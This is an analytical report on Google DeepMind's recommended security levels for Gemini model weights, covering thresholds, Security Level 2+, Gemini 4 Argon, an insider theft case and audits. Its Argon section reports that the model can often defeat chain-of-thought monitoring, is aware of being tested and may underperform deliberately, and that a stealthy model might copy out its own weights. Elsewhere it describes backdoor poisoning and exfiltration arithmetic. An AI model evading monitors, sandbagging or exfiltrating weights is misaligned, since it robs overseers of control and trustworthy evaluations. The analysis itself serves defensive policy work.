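| Model | Date of document | Nearest threshold | Level recommended at the CCL | Statement on the security of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | Cyber: alert reached, CCL not reached | SL2 | None |
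| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | CBRN: alert reached, CCL not ruled out until later; cyber: alert reached | SL2 for both | "Aligned with RAND SL2"; no measures or evidence |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Cyber: alert reached, CCL not reached | SL2 | Seven general measures; no RAND level |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Cyber: alert reached, CCL not reached | SL2 | None of its own; refers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for mitigations |

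### Why an alert does not bring the recommended level into play

Google's framework ties its recommended security levels to CCLs. Reaching the lower alert threshold leads to a response plan, but the framework recommends no security level until a model reaches the CCL.

The one exception is a model that Google DeepMind labels "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and mitigates accordingly, as it explained in the Gemini 3 Pro report. Google could not rule out the CCL for Deep Think in August 2025, which probably explains why Deep Think's card is the only one of the four with a RAND level.

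An alert arguably should not automatically raise the security level. Alerts are meant to come early, so some will be false alarms, and a company that tightened security after every alert would slow its researchers because of capabilities that might be years away. Deployment mitigations are easier to add as a precaution. Google did this for Gemini 3 Pro, releasing it with cyber and CBRN safeguards although the model had reached neither CCL.

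The gap has probably mattered little at SL2. If Google had SL2 in place by August 2025, as it claimed, a model that later reached the cyber or CBRN threshold would have had the recommended protection from the first day. The gap is more serious for AI research. Google recommended SL3 and SL4 for that domain but has never claimed in these documents to have reached either.

### How much warning Google gets

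Google calls the distance between an alert threshold and its CCL a safety buffer. Once a model crosses the alert threshold, Google can no longer assume that the models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the CCL.

The length of the warning has varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the cyber alert threshold in spring 2025, and in February 2026 Google still placed its newest model below the cyber CCL, although it had redefined that CCL. For CBRN there was hardly any warning. In May 2025 Google was confident that models developed before its next regular tests were unlikely to reach the CBRN CCL. Less than three months later it announced that Deep Think had passed the alert threshold and might have reached the CCL. Google later concluded that it had not.

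Security can take longer to build, about a year for most of the measures that RAND called urgent. Suppose a future Gemini model passes the alert for AI research in January, its successor reaches the acceleration threshold in June, and Google needs a year from the alert to complete SL3. The successor's weights would then be below the recommended security level for seven months, and Google would have to stop work on the model or find another ground for accepting it. SL4 would probably take even longer because it requires special hardware.

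Google could avoid the gap by starting before the alert, and it may have done so. Its May 2025 response plan included faster work on mitigations, but Google did not specify whether these included security as well as deployment safeguards.

The theft of a model before it reaches a CCL can also do damage later. Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, and in about three months raised the score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, from 31 to 77 per cent. Someone who stole Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 would have had Google's starting point for the stronger model, but would still have needed the means to train it further, which a rival developer or a state might have. A thief could therefore push a model past a threshold that Google had correctly judged it to be below, and Google could not recover the stolen copy by strengthening its security afterwards.

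## Since April 2026: Security Level 2+ and the models assessed under it

In version 3.1 of the framework, published on 17 April 2026, Google raised its recommendation for CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation from SL2 to a level of its own, Security Level 2+. It kept its recommendations of SL3 for accelerating AI research and SL4 for fully automating it. Six months later, Google released Gemini 4 Argon and could not rule out that the model was approaching the cyber and CBRN thresholds.

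### What Google added to SL2

Google DeepMind uses SL2 as the baseline for 2+ and adds measures "designed to address risks from insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors". It gives these examples:

- a team dedicated to insider risk
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- review of training data for signs of tampering
- a rule that systems may process untrusted inputs only in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where malicious code can do little damage
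- red-team exercises that imitate well-resourced attackers, including "advanced persistent threat" groups, the industry's name for skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time, often on behalf of a state
- specialists who search for intruders before any alarm goes off, and a team that can respond to an incident at any hour

The review of training data is on the list to guard against unauthorised modification of the weights, not theft. Google now treats modification as a threat alongside theft, on the grounds that either can remove a model's safeguards. Someone able to alter the weights could train the model to drop its refusals whenever a user types a particular phrase, and Google might keep offering the modified model to customers without noticing. An attacker with no access at all could try to achieve the same result by planting documents on websites from which Google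 collects training data.

Security against theft only partly protects against tampering. RAND's SL3 rule that two people must approve changes to sensitive code makes tampering harder, but its limits on outgoing data don't, because someone can tamper with a model without moving it off the company's systems. RAND graded its levels by how well they resist theft, so a RAND level is a poor guide to how well a company resists tampering.

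### Between SL2 and SL3

The attackers Google names for Security Level 2+ include nearly everyone in RAND's OC3 class, so 2+ is almost SL3 by that standard, but its security measures are closer to SL2.

| | RAND SL2 | Google's 2+ | RAND SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Professional opportunists | The same, plus insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | The same, plus crime syndicates and insiders |
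| Aim | Likely thwart most of their efforts | "Address risks" from the added attackers | Likely thwart the added attackers |
| Staff checks | Insiders are outside the threat model | Background checks for staff with sensitive access (example) | Background checks for all employees |
| Who can read the weights directly | The relevant development team | No change listed | Nobody |
| Limits on outgoing data | None | None listed | Limits on the interfaces to the weights |
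| Watching for intruders | A log that staff can review | Active searches, and response at any hour (examples) | Automated and human monitoring of traffic |

Google DeepMind puts the boundary between 2+ and SL3 in much the same place. Its examples for 2+ include none of the measures it adds at SL3 against unilateral access, exfiltration and weak infrastructure. Google now builds its SL3 and SL4 on 2+ instead of SL2, so its description of the higher levels also includes the insider measures.

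Background checks and an insider-risk team make it less likely that someone who would steal the weights gets access or goes unnoticed. SL3 prevents a person who already has access from copying the weights while acting alone.

Without a limit on outgoing data, defenders must notice a theft and stop it before the copying finishes. A one-terabyte file takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If a response team needs an hour to notice the transfer and cut it off, the thief gets 45 per cent of the file. If he has first compressed the weights to a tenth of their size, as RAND advises defenders to assume, he finishes in about 13 minutes. Under the limit of 400 kilobytes an hour in RAND's SL3 example, he would get only 400 kilobytes in that hour. The connection speed and response time are hypothetical, and a thief might copy slowly to avoid notice, in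 which case active searches would help most. Google may also have output limits that it doesn't mention, but it does not include them in the level it recommends for these models.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, sets a higher security level for cyber than Google does. In its sample cyber tier, the developer must meet RAND's SL3 goal before developing a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR does not present the template as its own recommendation and warns that the sample measures may not be sufficient. Google defines its cyber threshold by expected harm rather than task length, so the two thresholds may not coincide.

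### What the wording leaves open

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a GovAI researcher in a personal capacity, calls the update a meaningful improvement and says that Google "commits to a higher security standard for misuse risks". "Commits" is too strong, since Google's own words for Level 2+ are "define and recommend". Reaching the level is still only one way for Google's own models to pass the acceptance test, though the test's conditions now read more like a complete list because the words "for example" have been removed.

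The reviewer's criticisms fit the weaker verb better. Google says it may involve outside parties "as needed", but doesn't specify when, in what role or with what information. The reviewer contrasts this with Anthropic, which has said it will seek external review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions. If Google made a similar promise about the security of its weights, someone outside the company could check whether Security Level 2+ was in place.

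No measure on Google's list is compulsory either, since the additions only "may include" them. Google could reach 2+ through other measures that addressed the same attackers. Google DeepMind also says that it may decide on specific mitigations only when a model reaches a threshold, because it cannot always foresee what will suit models beyond the current frontier. Waiting is sensible for threats nobody has seen yet, but the need for an insider-risk team and a round-the-clock response team is already clear, and both take time to recruit.

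Some of the examples may require little change at Google. Elsewhere in version 3.1, Google lists background checks and access restrictions among the baseline controls it already relies on against employees who misuse a model, and concludes that it needs no further controls against them at this stage. That passage is about misuse, not theft, but staff screening is also one of the six examples, so Google already has that one at least partly in place.

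Google kept its 2025 reasons, which fit the new level less well. Its claim that the likely users of a CBRN model are unlikely to pose an OC3-level theft threat was an argument for stopping at SL2. SL2+ is aimed at insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, which makes sense only if an actor at about the OC3 level might steal the model. Google may have come to worry about thieves who pass the weights on, or it may have raised the level for some other reason without updating its explanation. For cyber and manipulation, its reasons are mostly about the drawbacks of setting the level too high, so they help explain why it did not choose SL3 but not why it moved up from SL2. The list of changes at the end of the document gives only the purpose of the new level, which is protection against non-state actors and insider threats.

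Google recommends no security level for the two new tracked capability levels (TCLs), which mark significant but less than severe risk. One covers models that help low- to medium-resourced actors carry out CBRN attacks with significant harm. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. The acceptance test for the CBRN level refers to "the recommended security level stated below", but Google states none for it, so it would have to judge the security adequate on some other ground. The test for the stealth level requires only such a judgement.

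The reviewer adds that Google does not explain how significant CBRN harm differs from severe harm. That distinction determines whether a model's weights have a recommended security level of 2+ or no recommended level.

A model might cross a threshold during training, some time before the full capability assessment shows that 2+ applies, and a thief can take its weights from the day they exist. Google does the full assessment before first releasing a new model outside the company, and checks later versions for large gains in ability. It says it also manages risk "as appropriate" during development. Alert thresholds should narrow the gap if Google sets them well. For low-risk releases to a small number of trusted testers, Google may skip the full assessment if the responsible internal body accepts the risk.

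Google did little to publicise the change in recommended security. It added a short note on version 3.1 to the September 2025 announcement by Flynn and colleagues. The note covered the tracked levels and the fuller account of Google's risk process, but not Security Level 2+.

### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Google signed in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories set a security goal that specifies which attackers their protections should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Google names almost the same attackers in its definition of 2+. In its template, METR summarises the measures that follow from the Code as encrypting the weights, limiting unmonitored internal access to them, and protecting against insider threats. Google probably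 wrote 2+ partly with the Code in mind, although it does not say so. The GovAI researcher's observation that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, does not appear to have written a separate compliance document supports this inference.

The Code's exemption is narrower than Google's. As METR paraphrases it, developers do not have to apply these protections to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Google's acceptance test also allows comparison with models whose weights are unpublished but poorly secured. If this reading is right, a company relying on that comparison might pass Google's test without meeting the Code's requirements.

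California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, between versions 3.0 and 3.1. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but the Act prescribes no security level. This wording is a plausible source for Google's new references to unauthorised modification, though Google gives no reason for them.

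The duty to comply gives some legal weight to what is otherwise only a recommendation. If Google uses the Frontier Safety Framework to comply with the Act, leaving a model below 2+ without using one of the exceptions could break the law. Using an exception presumably would not, because Google would be following its framework as written.

### Gemini 4 Argon

In late July 2026, version 3.1 was still the latest version listed on Google DeepMind's website, and the same page offered a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro. In October, Google assessed Argon against thresholds with the same names as those in version 3.1.

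Google first released Argon to trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Google said the model could find, confirm and repair critical flaws without human help. It reportedly found a flaw, missed by earlier frontier models, that exposed sensitive personal data in hospital software. On 13 October, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

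Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report's executive summary in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*. In the summary, Google describes a significant step up in capability and lists three thresholds that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching". The table combines these thresholds with two findings on AI research from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

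| Threshold | Google's finding for Argon | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber CCL | Cannot rule out that the model is approaching it | 2+ |
| CBRN CCL, for biological information | Cannot rule out that the model is approaching it | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Cannot rule out that the model is approaching it | None |
| Acceleration of AI research CCL | "No significant end-to-end acceleration" | SL3 |
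| Full automation of AI research CCL | Some components "getting automated", with humans still involved | SL4 |

The word "approaching" makes it unclear whether the recommendation of 2+ applies to Argon. In 2025 Google treated models it labelled "cannot rule out being at the CCL" as if they had reached the threshold. A model that may be approaching a CCL could still be below it, like the earlier models that had crossed only the alert threshold for cyber. But Google says it put mitigations in place in response to Argon's new capabilities, which suggests that it treated them as more than another early warning. Mowshowitz takes the summary to mean that Argon has potentially crossed key thresholds, and calls the report's own table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

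If Google did treat Argon as though it had reached the capability levels for two kinds of misuse, Argon is the first model to which Security Level 2+ applies, and it applies for both. The nearest precedent is Deep Think, whose weights Google described as aligned with SL2. To make a comparable statement about Argon, Google would have to say that its weights are aligned with 2+.

The report's "Safety and Security Mitigations" chapter has sections on training, safeguards while the model runs, monitoring after launch, control of the model's own behaviour, and trusted access. None of the headings is about protecting the weights. This is weak evidence, since Google could name a security level under any of them, and the claim about Deep Think took up only one sentence. But the chapter's structure shows that Google's emphasis is on what people and the model can do while Google holds the weights.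 Mowshowitz wanted more detail on the mitigations and attributes the vagueness to trade secrets.

The staged release may have created weights that are more useful to steal. Help Net Security reports that Google planned to give the defenders and its own internal teams a version of Argon without cyber guardrails. If the guardrails are only filters around the model, both versions can share the same weights, so the unguarded version gives a thief nothing extra. If they include refusal training, the unguarded version has separate weights that a thief could use for attacks immediately. A skilled thief could remove the refusals anyway, so the unguarded weights would matter most to buyers who can't retrain a model.

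### A stealthy model and the limits of testing

The stealth finding also concerns weight security, because a model capable of stealth might try to copy out its own weights. For this threshold, Google relies on monitoring instead of a security level. According to Mowshowitz, Google's monitors read Argon's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts) and follow its actions, and a dedicated team responds to what they find. Google calls reading this reasoning one of its most effective techniques. It avoids training the model directly against the monitors, because that might teach the model to hide its intentions.

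Mowshowitz also reports that Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a motive to, though it then does worse on hard tasks. This drop in performance is more reassuring the harder it would be for the model to smuggle out its weights, but Google's examples for 2+ include nothing that would slow the transfer itself.

Recommended security levels depend on test results, so a model that recognises tests poses another problem. If a model held back during a biology test, Google might place it below the CBRN threshold and recommend no security level for its weights. Google's CBRN assessment of Argon includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Mowshowitz writes that Argon is much more aware of being tested than earlier models, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affected the results. Google declined to rule out that Argon had reached the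 CBRN threshold, which gives some protection against this error because it allows for the possibility that the model is more capable than it appeared.

### How near the SL3 threshold is

Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, so by its account Argon has not brought the company to the level at which it recommends SL3. The summary also does not list the research thresholds among those Google could not rule out.

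The finding comes from a new kind of assessment. Google had previously relied on RE-Bench scores, but for Argon it also assessed how far AI had automated research within Google DeepMind. The new assessment is closer to what the threshold describes, but outsiders can't repeat it because only Google has the records of its research.

Google's second finding, that some components of AI research are becoming automated, is compatible with the first. If a model does some of the work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

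overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share done at the old speed + share done by the model ÷ 10)

If a fifth of the work is automated, research runs only about 1.2 times as fast. If half is automated, it runs 1.8 times as fast, and if four-fifths is, 3.6 times. To double the pace, the example Google gave in February 2025 and later dropped, the model would have to do about 56 per cent of the work. The tenfold figure is invented, and real research does not divide so neatly, but generally automating the first components changes the overall pace very little, and each further one changes it more than the last. "No significant acceleration" could therefore stop being true fairly quickly, whereas SL3 might take a year or more to build.

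Argon already does substantial engineering work at Google. Help Net Security reports that its agents freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory across Google's data centres and replaced 32,000 lines of code in a video decoder. Other agents are rewriting more than 800,000 lines of an operating system's core, and Google is still auditing and testing that work. None of this is AI research, and faster software does not prove faster AI progress. But AI research also depends on large amounts of code and computing power, so a model with these skills could plausibly take over more of that research.

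## Whether Google's actual protections match the recommended levels

In August 2025, Google described the security of its models as aligned with Security Level 2 (SL2). It has since raised its recommendation for dangerous misuse capabilities to SL2+, and it recommends SL3 for a model that speeds up AI research. Outsiders cannot inspect Google's servers, so they have to judge whether it meets these levels from its own descriptions, estimates by people who work with AI companies, and what became public when one of its engineers stole AI secrets.

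### What Google says it does

In version 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind says it implements "state-of-the-art security mitigations" through its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) and Google's shared security infrastructure. SAIF is Google's general approach to securing AI systems, from data to finished applications. Its six elements are strong foundations, detection and response, automated defences, consistent controls across platforms, controls that adapt to new threats, and end-to-end risk assessment. A company could follow all six at either SL2 or SL4, so Google's use of SAIF does not show which attackers it can stop.

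Google does not say who carries out the penetration tests of this infrastructure, how often, or whether the testers try to reach the weights. A penetration test could be an attack on a login page or an attempt to steal a copy of Gemini's weights.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long technical paper from Google DeepMind, gives more detail in a short section on securing weights. The section first acknowledges that many people end up with access to a large model's weights because so many teams work on it. It then describes three layers of defence.

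The innermost concern is limiting access to people who need the weights, and only for as long as they need them. Everyone must prove their identity with a strong method such as a security key. A dedicated team monitors who has access and how they use it, so that it can withdraw unnecessary access and spot unusual behaviour, such as that of an employee tricked by an outsider.

Google DeepMind also wants the systems around the model hardened at every stage from early training to everyday use, with logs, detection of exfiltration, and searches for copies stored in the wrong place. Other software should reach the model only through a narrow interface, so that defenders have one place to watch for theft.

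The paper says attackers or insiders can get past some of these defences, so it adds confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted while the model runs. A user can check remotely that the hardware is genuine and runs the expected code. Training a model this way would require bigger changes to the infrastructure than serving a finished one, and would make it harder for engineers to find faults. The paper's examples of suitable hardware are AMD and Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 chip. They do not include Google's own TPUs, on which its highest security tier of 2024 depended.

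### General security and protection of the weights

The table sorts these measures by what they protect and by the lowest RAND level whose goal they mainly serve. The placements are approximate because Google gives no figures.

| Measure | What it protects | RAND goal | How firmly Google states it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF | AI systems in general | None in particular | Says it uses it |
| Shared infrastructure with penetration tests | The whole company | SL2, or higher with more capable testers | Says it has it |
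| Security keys | The whole company | SL2 | Advice |
| Access only for those who need it | The weights | SL2, or SL3 if nobody can read the weights directly | Advice |
| Searches for misplaced copies | The weights | SL2 | Advice |
| A team that watches how people use their access | The weights and related systems | SL3 | Written as a fact |
| Narrow interfaces with defences against exfiltration | The weights | SL3 | Advice in 2025; hardened interfaces "important" in version 3.1 |
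| Confidential computing | The weights | SL4 | A promising option |

Most of the security measures Google says it has are general, and it presents most measures designed for weights as recommendations for developers. The dedicated team is an exception, but Google describes it in the present tense in only one sentence, surrounded by advice, so it may be an ideal rather than an existing team. The safety report for Gemini 3 Pro listed protections already in place for the model's parameters, but only under broad headings such as physical security.

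SL2 consists largely of good industry practice, so a company's general security can meet most of its requirements. General security does much less for SL3, because an employee with a grudge is already inside most of the company's defences. Google's descriptions therefore make it believable that Google meets SL2, give some reason to think that it is working on SL3, and offer hardly any evidence about SL4. Security Level 2+ is harder to judge, because Google lists only examples of the level's measures and describes only one of them, background checks, as already in place.

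Google also says that its "overall security posture" may commonly exceed the recommended levels. Even if this is true, a company could be well above SL2 in most respects and still have one poorly protected copy of the weights, and stealing that copy would be enough to obtain the model.

### What outsiders estimate

In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4, while some companies were much further behind. She added that no company states this publicly. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which then had about 40 members from across the industry.

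Thiergart's position gives her access to people who know how the companies protect their weights, but she did not explain how she made the estimate and gave no level for Google. She said that most people regard Google as one of the leaders in security. If they are right, her estimate would put Google at SL2 or above in May 2025, which is consistent with Google's own claim three months later. Her estimate and Google's claim are not fully independent, since some of what she knows probably comes from the companies' own staff.

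She also said that researchers' laptops and other machines sometimes still held weights. SL2 does not allow weights on laptops, so any company where this happened had not fully met SL2. She did not name the companies.

The estimate is also old. RAND thought companies could carry out most of its urgent measures within about a year, so a developer that was approaching SL3 in May 2025 could have reached it by now.

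The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave Google DeepMind a C in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Of the nine companies graded, only Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher. The index covers risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. None of these six domains is solely about protecting weights, so the grade doesn't show how well Google secures them. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story, seven researchers and governance experts graded the companies on public data and information that the companies supplied. A developer with excellent but secret protections could therefore get a worse grade than one with weak protections and a clear policy.

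The Future of Life Institute earlier compared five developers' published safety policies with the EU's Code of Practice. It noted that Google recommends a RAND security level for each misuse threshold and explains each recommendation. This finding also concerns only the text of version 3.0, not the protections Google has in place.

Nevo likewise drew on published policies when he wrote that the leading companies do not currently plan to secure their systems robustly. A company can do more than it promises, so his argument is stronger as a criticism of Google's policy than as an estimate of its security. The AI Lab Watch blog, which argued for SL3, found Google's claim to SL2 credible. These critics usually complain that Google aims too low, not that it misses its own target.

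### Below the level, or not shown to meet it

Version 3.1 of the framework defines Security Level 2+ and gives examples of measures, but it contains no evidence that the measures are in place. It is much easier to support the claim that Google has not published proof that it meets the level than the claim that its systems fall below it. The second claim requires evidence of a particular weakness, such as an employee's account, a failed test, or a theft by an attacker whom the level should stop.

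How far the second claim supports the first depends on how often a company with good security would say so. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Google meets SL3, and that a company below SL3 would never claim to meet it. The outsider then hears nothing:

chance that Google meets SL3 = (0.5 × s) ÷ (0.5 × s + 0.5)

Here s is the chance that a company at SL3 would stay silent. If s is 90 per cent, silence lowers the estimate only from 50 to 47 per cent, and if s is 50 per cent, it lowers the estimate to 33 per cent. These numbers are invented, but silence is weak evidence whenever secure companies also tend to stay silent.

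Google claimed SL2 security when its framework gave it a reason to, because it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN threshold. It has not reported that any Gemini model has reached a threshold for which it recommends SL3, so little can be inferred from the lack of an SL3 claim. The lack of an SL2+ claim would be more informative once a model reaches a misuse threshold.

### What Linwei Ding took

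The best-documented test of Google's defences against insiders is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined the company in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than two thousand pages of confidential information between about May 2022 and April 2023 by uploading them from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account.

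The pages described the technology for training and running large AI models. They covered the design of Google's TPU chips and systems, its GPU systems, and a custom network card, as well as the software that lets chips communicate and combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. The department's list does not include model weights.

Prosecutors have given different counts of the stolen files. They cited more than 1,000 files in the 2025 indictment, according to EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan*, and more than 500 confidential files at the trial, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

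While he was copying the files, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then began setting up his own company in China. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said he hid both connections from Google and had an intern use his Google ID card to make it look as though he was at the office while he was in China promoting his company.

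Google had security systems that should have caught the copying. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, a Google security manager testified that Ding evaded them by cutting and pasting the data in a way that removed identifying information. The Justice Department's announcement does not include the date Google noticed. But Ding kept copying for about 11 months, and he was still an employee eight months after he stopped, in December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. He resigned less than two weeks later.

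In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

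### What the theft suggests about the weights

Ding belongs in RAND's OC3 class, which includes industrial spies and dishonest employees. Prosecutors had presented his theft as one for the benefit of a state, but in his August order, which MLex quotes in *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge saw no indication that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. SL2 does not cover a thief who steals to build his own business, but SL3 should stop him.

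The theft is therefore compatible with Google having been fully at SL2 in 2022 and 2023. But it is evidence that Google's general security had not reached SL3 in practice, at least for documents. Google may have improved a great deal since then. Several of its examples for 2+ would address the warning signs in this case, since an insider-risk team could look for undisclosed outside jobs and for badges used while their owners are abroad.

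Weights are harder to steal this way because they are much larger. If each page contains about 5 kilobytes of text, two thousand pages come to 10 megabytes, and a one-terabyte model is 100,000 times as large. Under RAND's example of a strict output limit, 400 kilobytes an hour, it would take 25 hours to copy out all of Ding's pages and about 285 years to copy out the model. A terabyte is also too large to cut and paste. A company with limits of this kind could therefore fail to stop Ding and still protect its weights well.

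The size of model weights may be a weaker barrier to theft than RAND assumed. RAND told defenders to assume that thieves could compress weights by a factor of at least ten. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports factors of 16 to 100 with little loss, using compression designed for theft. Thieves can make the files much smaller than ordinary compression does because they don't need the model to be quick to unpack and use.

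The difference in compression matters most where limits are loose. In RAND's example of 50 accounts with monthly limits, an attacker who controls all of them needs 20 months to remove a terabyte. Compressing the data 16 times cuts this to about five weeks, and compressing it 100 times cuts it to six days. Under the stricter limit, the attacker would need almost three years even at the highest compression.

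Brown and colleagues also tested defences and found that forensic watermarks, hidden marks that help trace a stolen model, were effective and cheap. A watermark could help Google discover a theft, though not prevent one. That would support Google's argument for moderate security on cyber models, which relies on society adapting after the weights leak.

Ding's documents could also make stolen weights more useful. Someone who steals a large model still needs chips and software to run it, and more of both to train it further. Google argued for SL3 rather than a higher level at the acceleration threshold because the speed-up would come from whole systems, not the model alone. Ding took plans for part of such a system, so Google cannot assume that a thief would have only the weights.

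### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can imitate Gemini without breaking into any system. In distillation, it sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model behaves somewhat like the original but has different weights. Nevo's list of attacks, taken from RAND, also includes model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to work out facts about the model itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues showing that someone with ordinary query access can gradually recover approximate weights or architectural details.

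Extraction is closer to theft than distillation is, because it can reveal information about the weights, while distillation does not. If a competitor's chatbot turned out to copy Gemini's style and skills, that would not be evidence that anyone had reached the weights on Google's servers, or that Google's security was below SL2.

The defences also differ. Someone who distils a model does so through Google's service, so Google can limit queries, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. None of these measures work against someone who has stolen the weights. Refusal training also helps against distillation, because the new model cannot be trained on answers that the original declines to give. The *Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* paper suggests that refusals might keep dangerous capabilities out of the distilled model.

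Strict security for the weights does little against distillation, which uses the answers Google sends to its customers. If distillation became good enough to reproduce a dangerous capability, securing the weights at SL3 or SL4 would protect less than it seems to. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that it would need ways to detect and limit distillation attempts if the threat proved plausible.

### A large cloud company's head start

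Google starts from a stronger position than a young AI company. It runs its own data centres, designs its own chips and has long protected services that criminals and states want to break into, so it does not have to build basic access control or a security team from nothing. This is a good reason to believe the SL2 claim, even without published evidence.

Google's advantage as a cloud company is smaller at SL3. A cloud company normally keeps outsiders and customers away from data that its own systems must handle. SL3 requires it to keep its own researchers from reading the model weights they work on, which means changing how they do their jobs. Google's long experience with outside attackers does not show whether it has made that change.

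Size also brings problems. Nevo notes that leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code, which makes their software hard to secure, and he links to an article about Google's code. A big company also has more employees who might be bribed or tricked, and more places where someone may have left a copy of the weights. Despite the advantages of its scale, Google did not prevent Ding from uploading its secrets to an account on its own cloud service.

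### What disclosure would give away

Google also has a security reason to disclose little about its protections. Knowing how much data can leave a server each hour, which staff can approve a copy, and what the monitoring system ignores would save an attacker weeks of exploration and reduce the risk of setting off an alarm.

A statement that the weights meet the SL3 goal reveals much less. It still helps thieves choose a target, since a crime syndicate that could use any of several models would go after the company with the lowest level. But this mainly harms the least protected developer, and customers and governments have the most reason to know about that developer's weakness. Google has already published some specifics, including its 2024 plan for confidential computing on TPUs and its examples for 2+.

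If outsiders could check such statements, companies would have a reason to make them. A developer at SL4 would announce its level, and people would then think less of those that stayed silent. A developer at SL3 would announce its own level to distinguish itself from those at SL2, and so on, until only the least secure developers stayed silent. This does not happen while outsiders cannot tell true claims from false ones, because a company with excellent security gains little from a claim that a careless competitor can also make.

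Google can also share information with a few people instead of the public. It already accepts this in principle. Version 3.1 of the framework says that what Google shares with governments about a dangerous model may include its mitigation plans, subject to confidentiality and security measures.

### What an audit could show

Auditors could confidentially examine the details that Google has reason to withhold, such as access lists, output limits and logs, and publish only a short result. Because Google follows RAND's goals and not its lists of measures, the auditors would also have to test whether the protections work against the attackers they are meant to stop.

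*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a method for testing safeguards against misuse that would suit this purpose. Testers identify the assumptions that the case for safety depends on and try to break them. They get extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort. To test a claim that its security meets SL3, Google could give testers a researcher's laptop and account, and a month to move a dummy file as large as Gemini's weights out of the network. Using a dummy file would avoid the risk of exposing the real weights.

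One success would be strong evidence against the claim, as long as the testers used only the means of an OC3 attacker. Failures are less conclusive. If each attempt has a chance p of success, then

chance that n independent attempts all fail = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had a 26 per cent chance of success, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that all ten fail. Ruling out a 5 per cent success rate with the same confidence would take 59 failures in a row. RAND's goal for SL3 is only to "likely thwart" such attackers, so ten failures in well-designed tests would be respectable evidence that the goal is met, though they would not show that a theft is very unlikely.

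The right auditor depends on the security level. Nevo writes that commercial penetration testing cannot reproduce state-sponsored attackers' advanced techniques. He wants American intelligence and military cyber agencies to test strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials, and to require rapid repairs. A good private firm could therefore check a claim to SL2 or SL2+, and much of a claim to SL3, but a convincing test of SL4 would probably need a government's help.

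A general certificate for Google's information security would be less useful than a dedicated audit. It would mostly cover the company-wide measures, which are the least doubtful part of Google's account, and could leave out who can copy the weights. Even a dedicated audit would apply only to the models and systems examined at the time. It would miss a forgotten copy on a server outside its scope, and a new training cluster could make its results out of date.

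A useful public summary would need only a paragraph to cover who did the test, when, on which models, against which class of attacker, and whether anyone extracted a copy of the weights. In version 3.1 of the framework, Google names neither an outside assessor nor a security level that the weights have passed.
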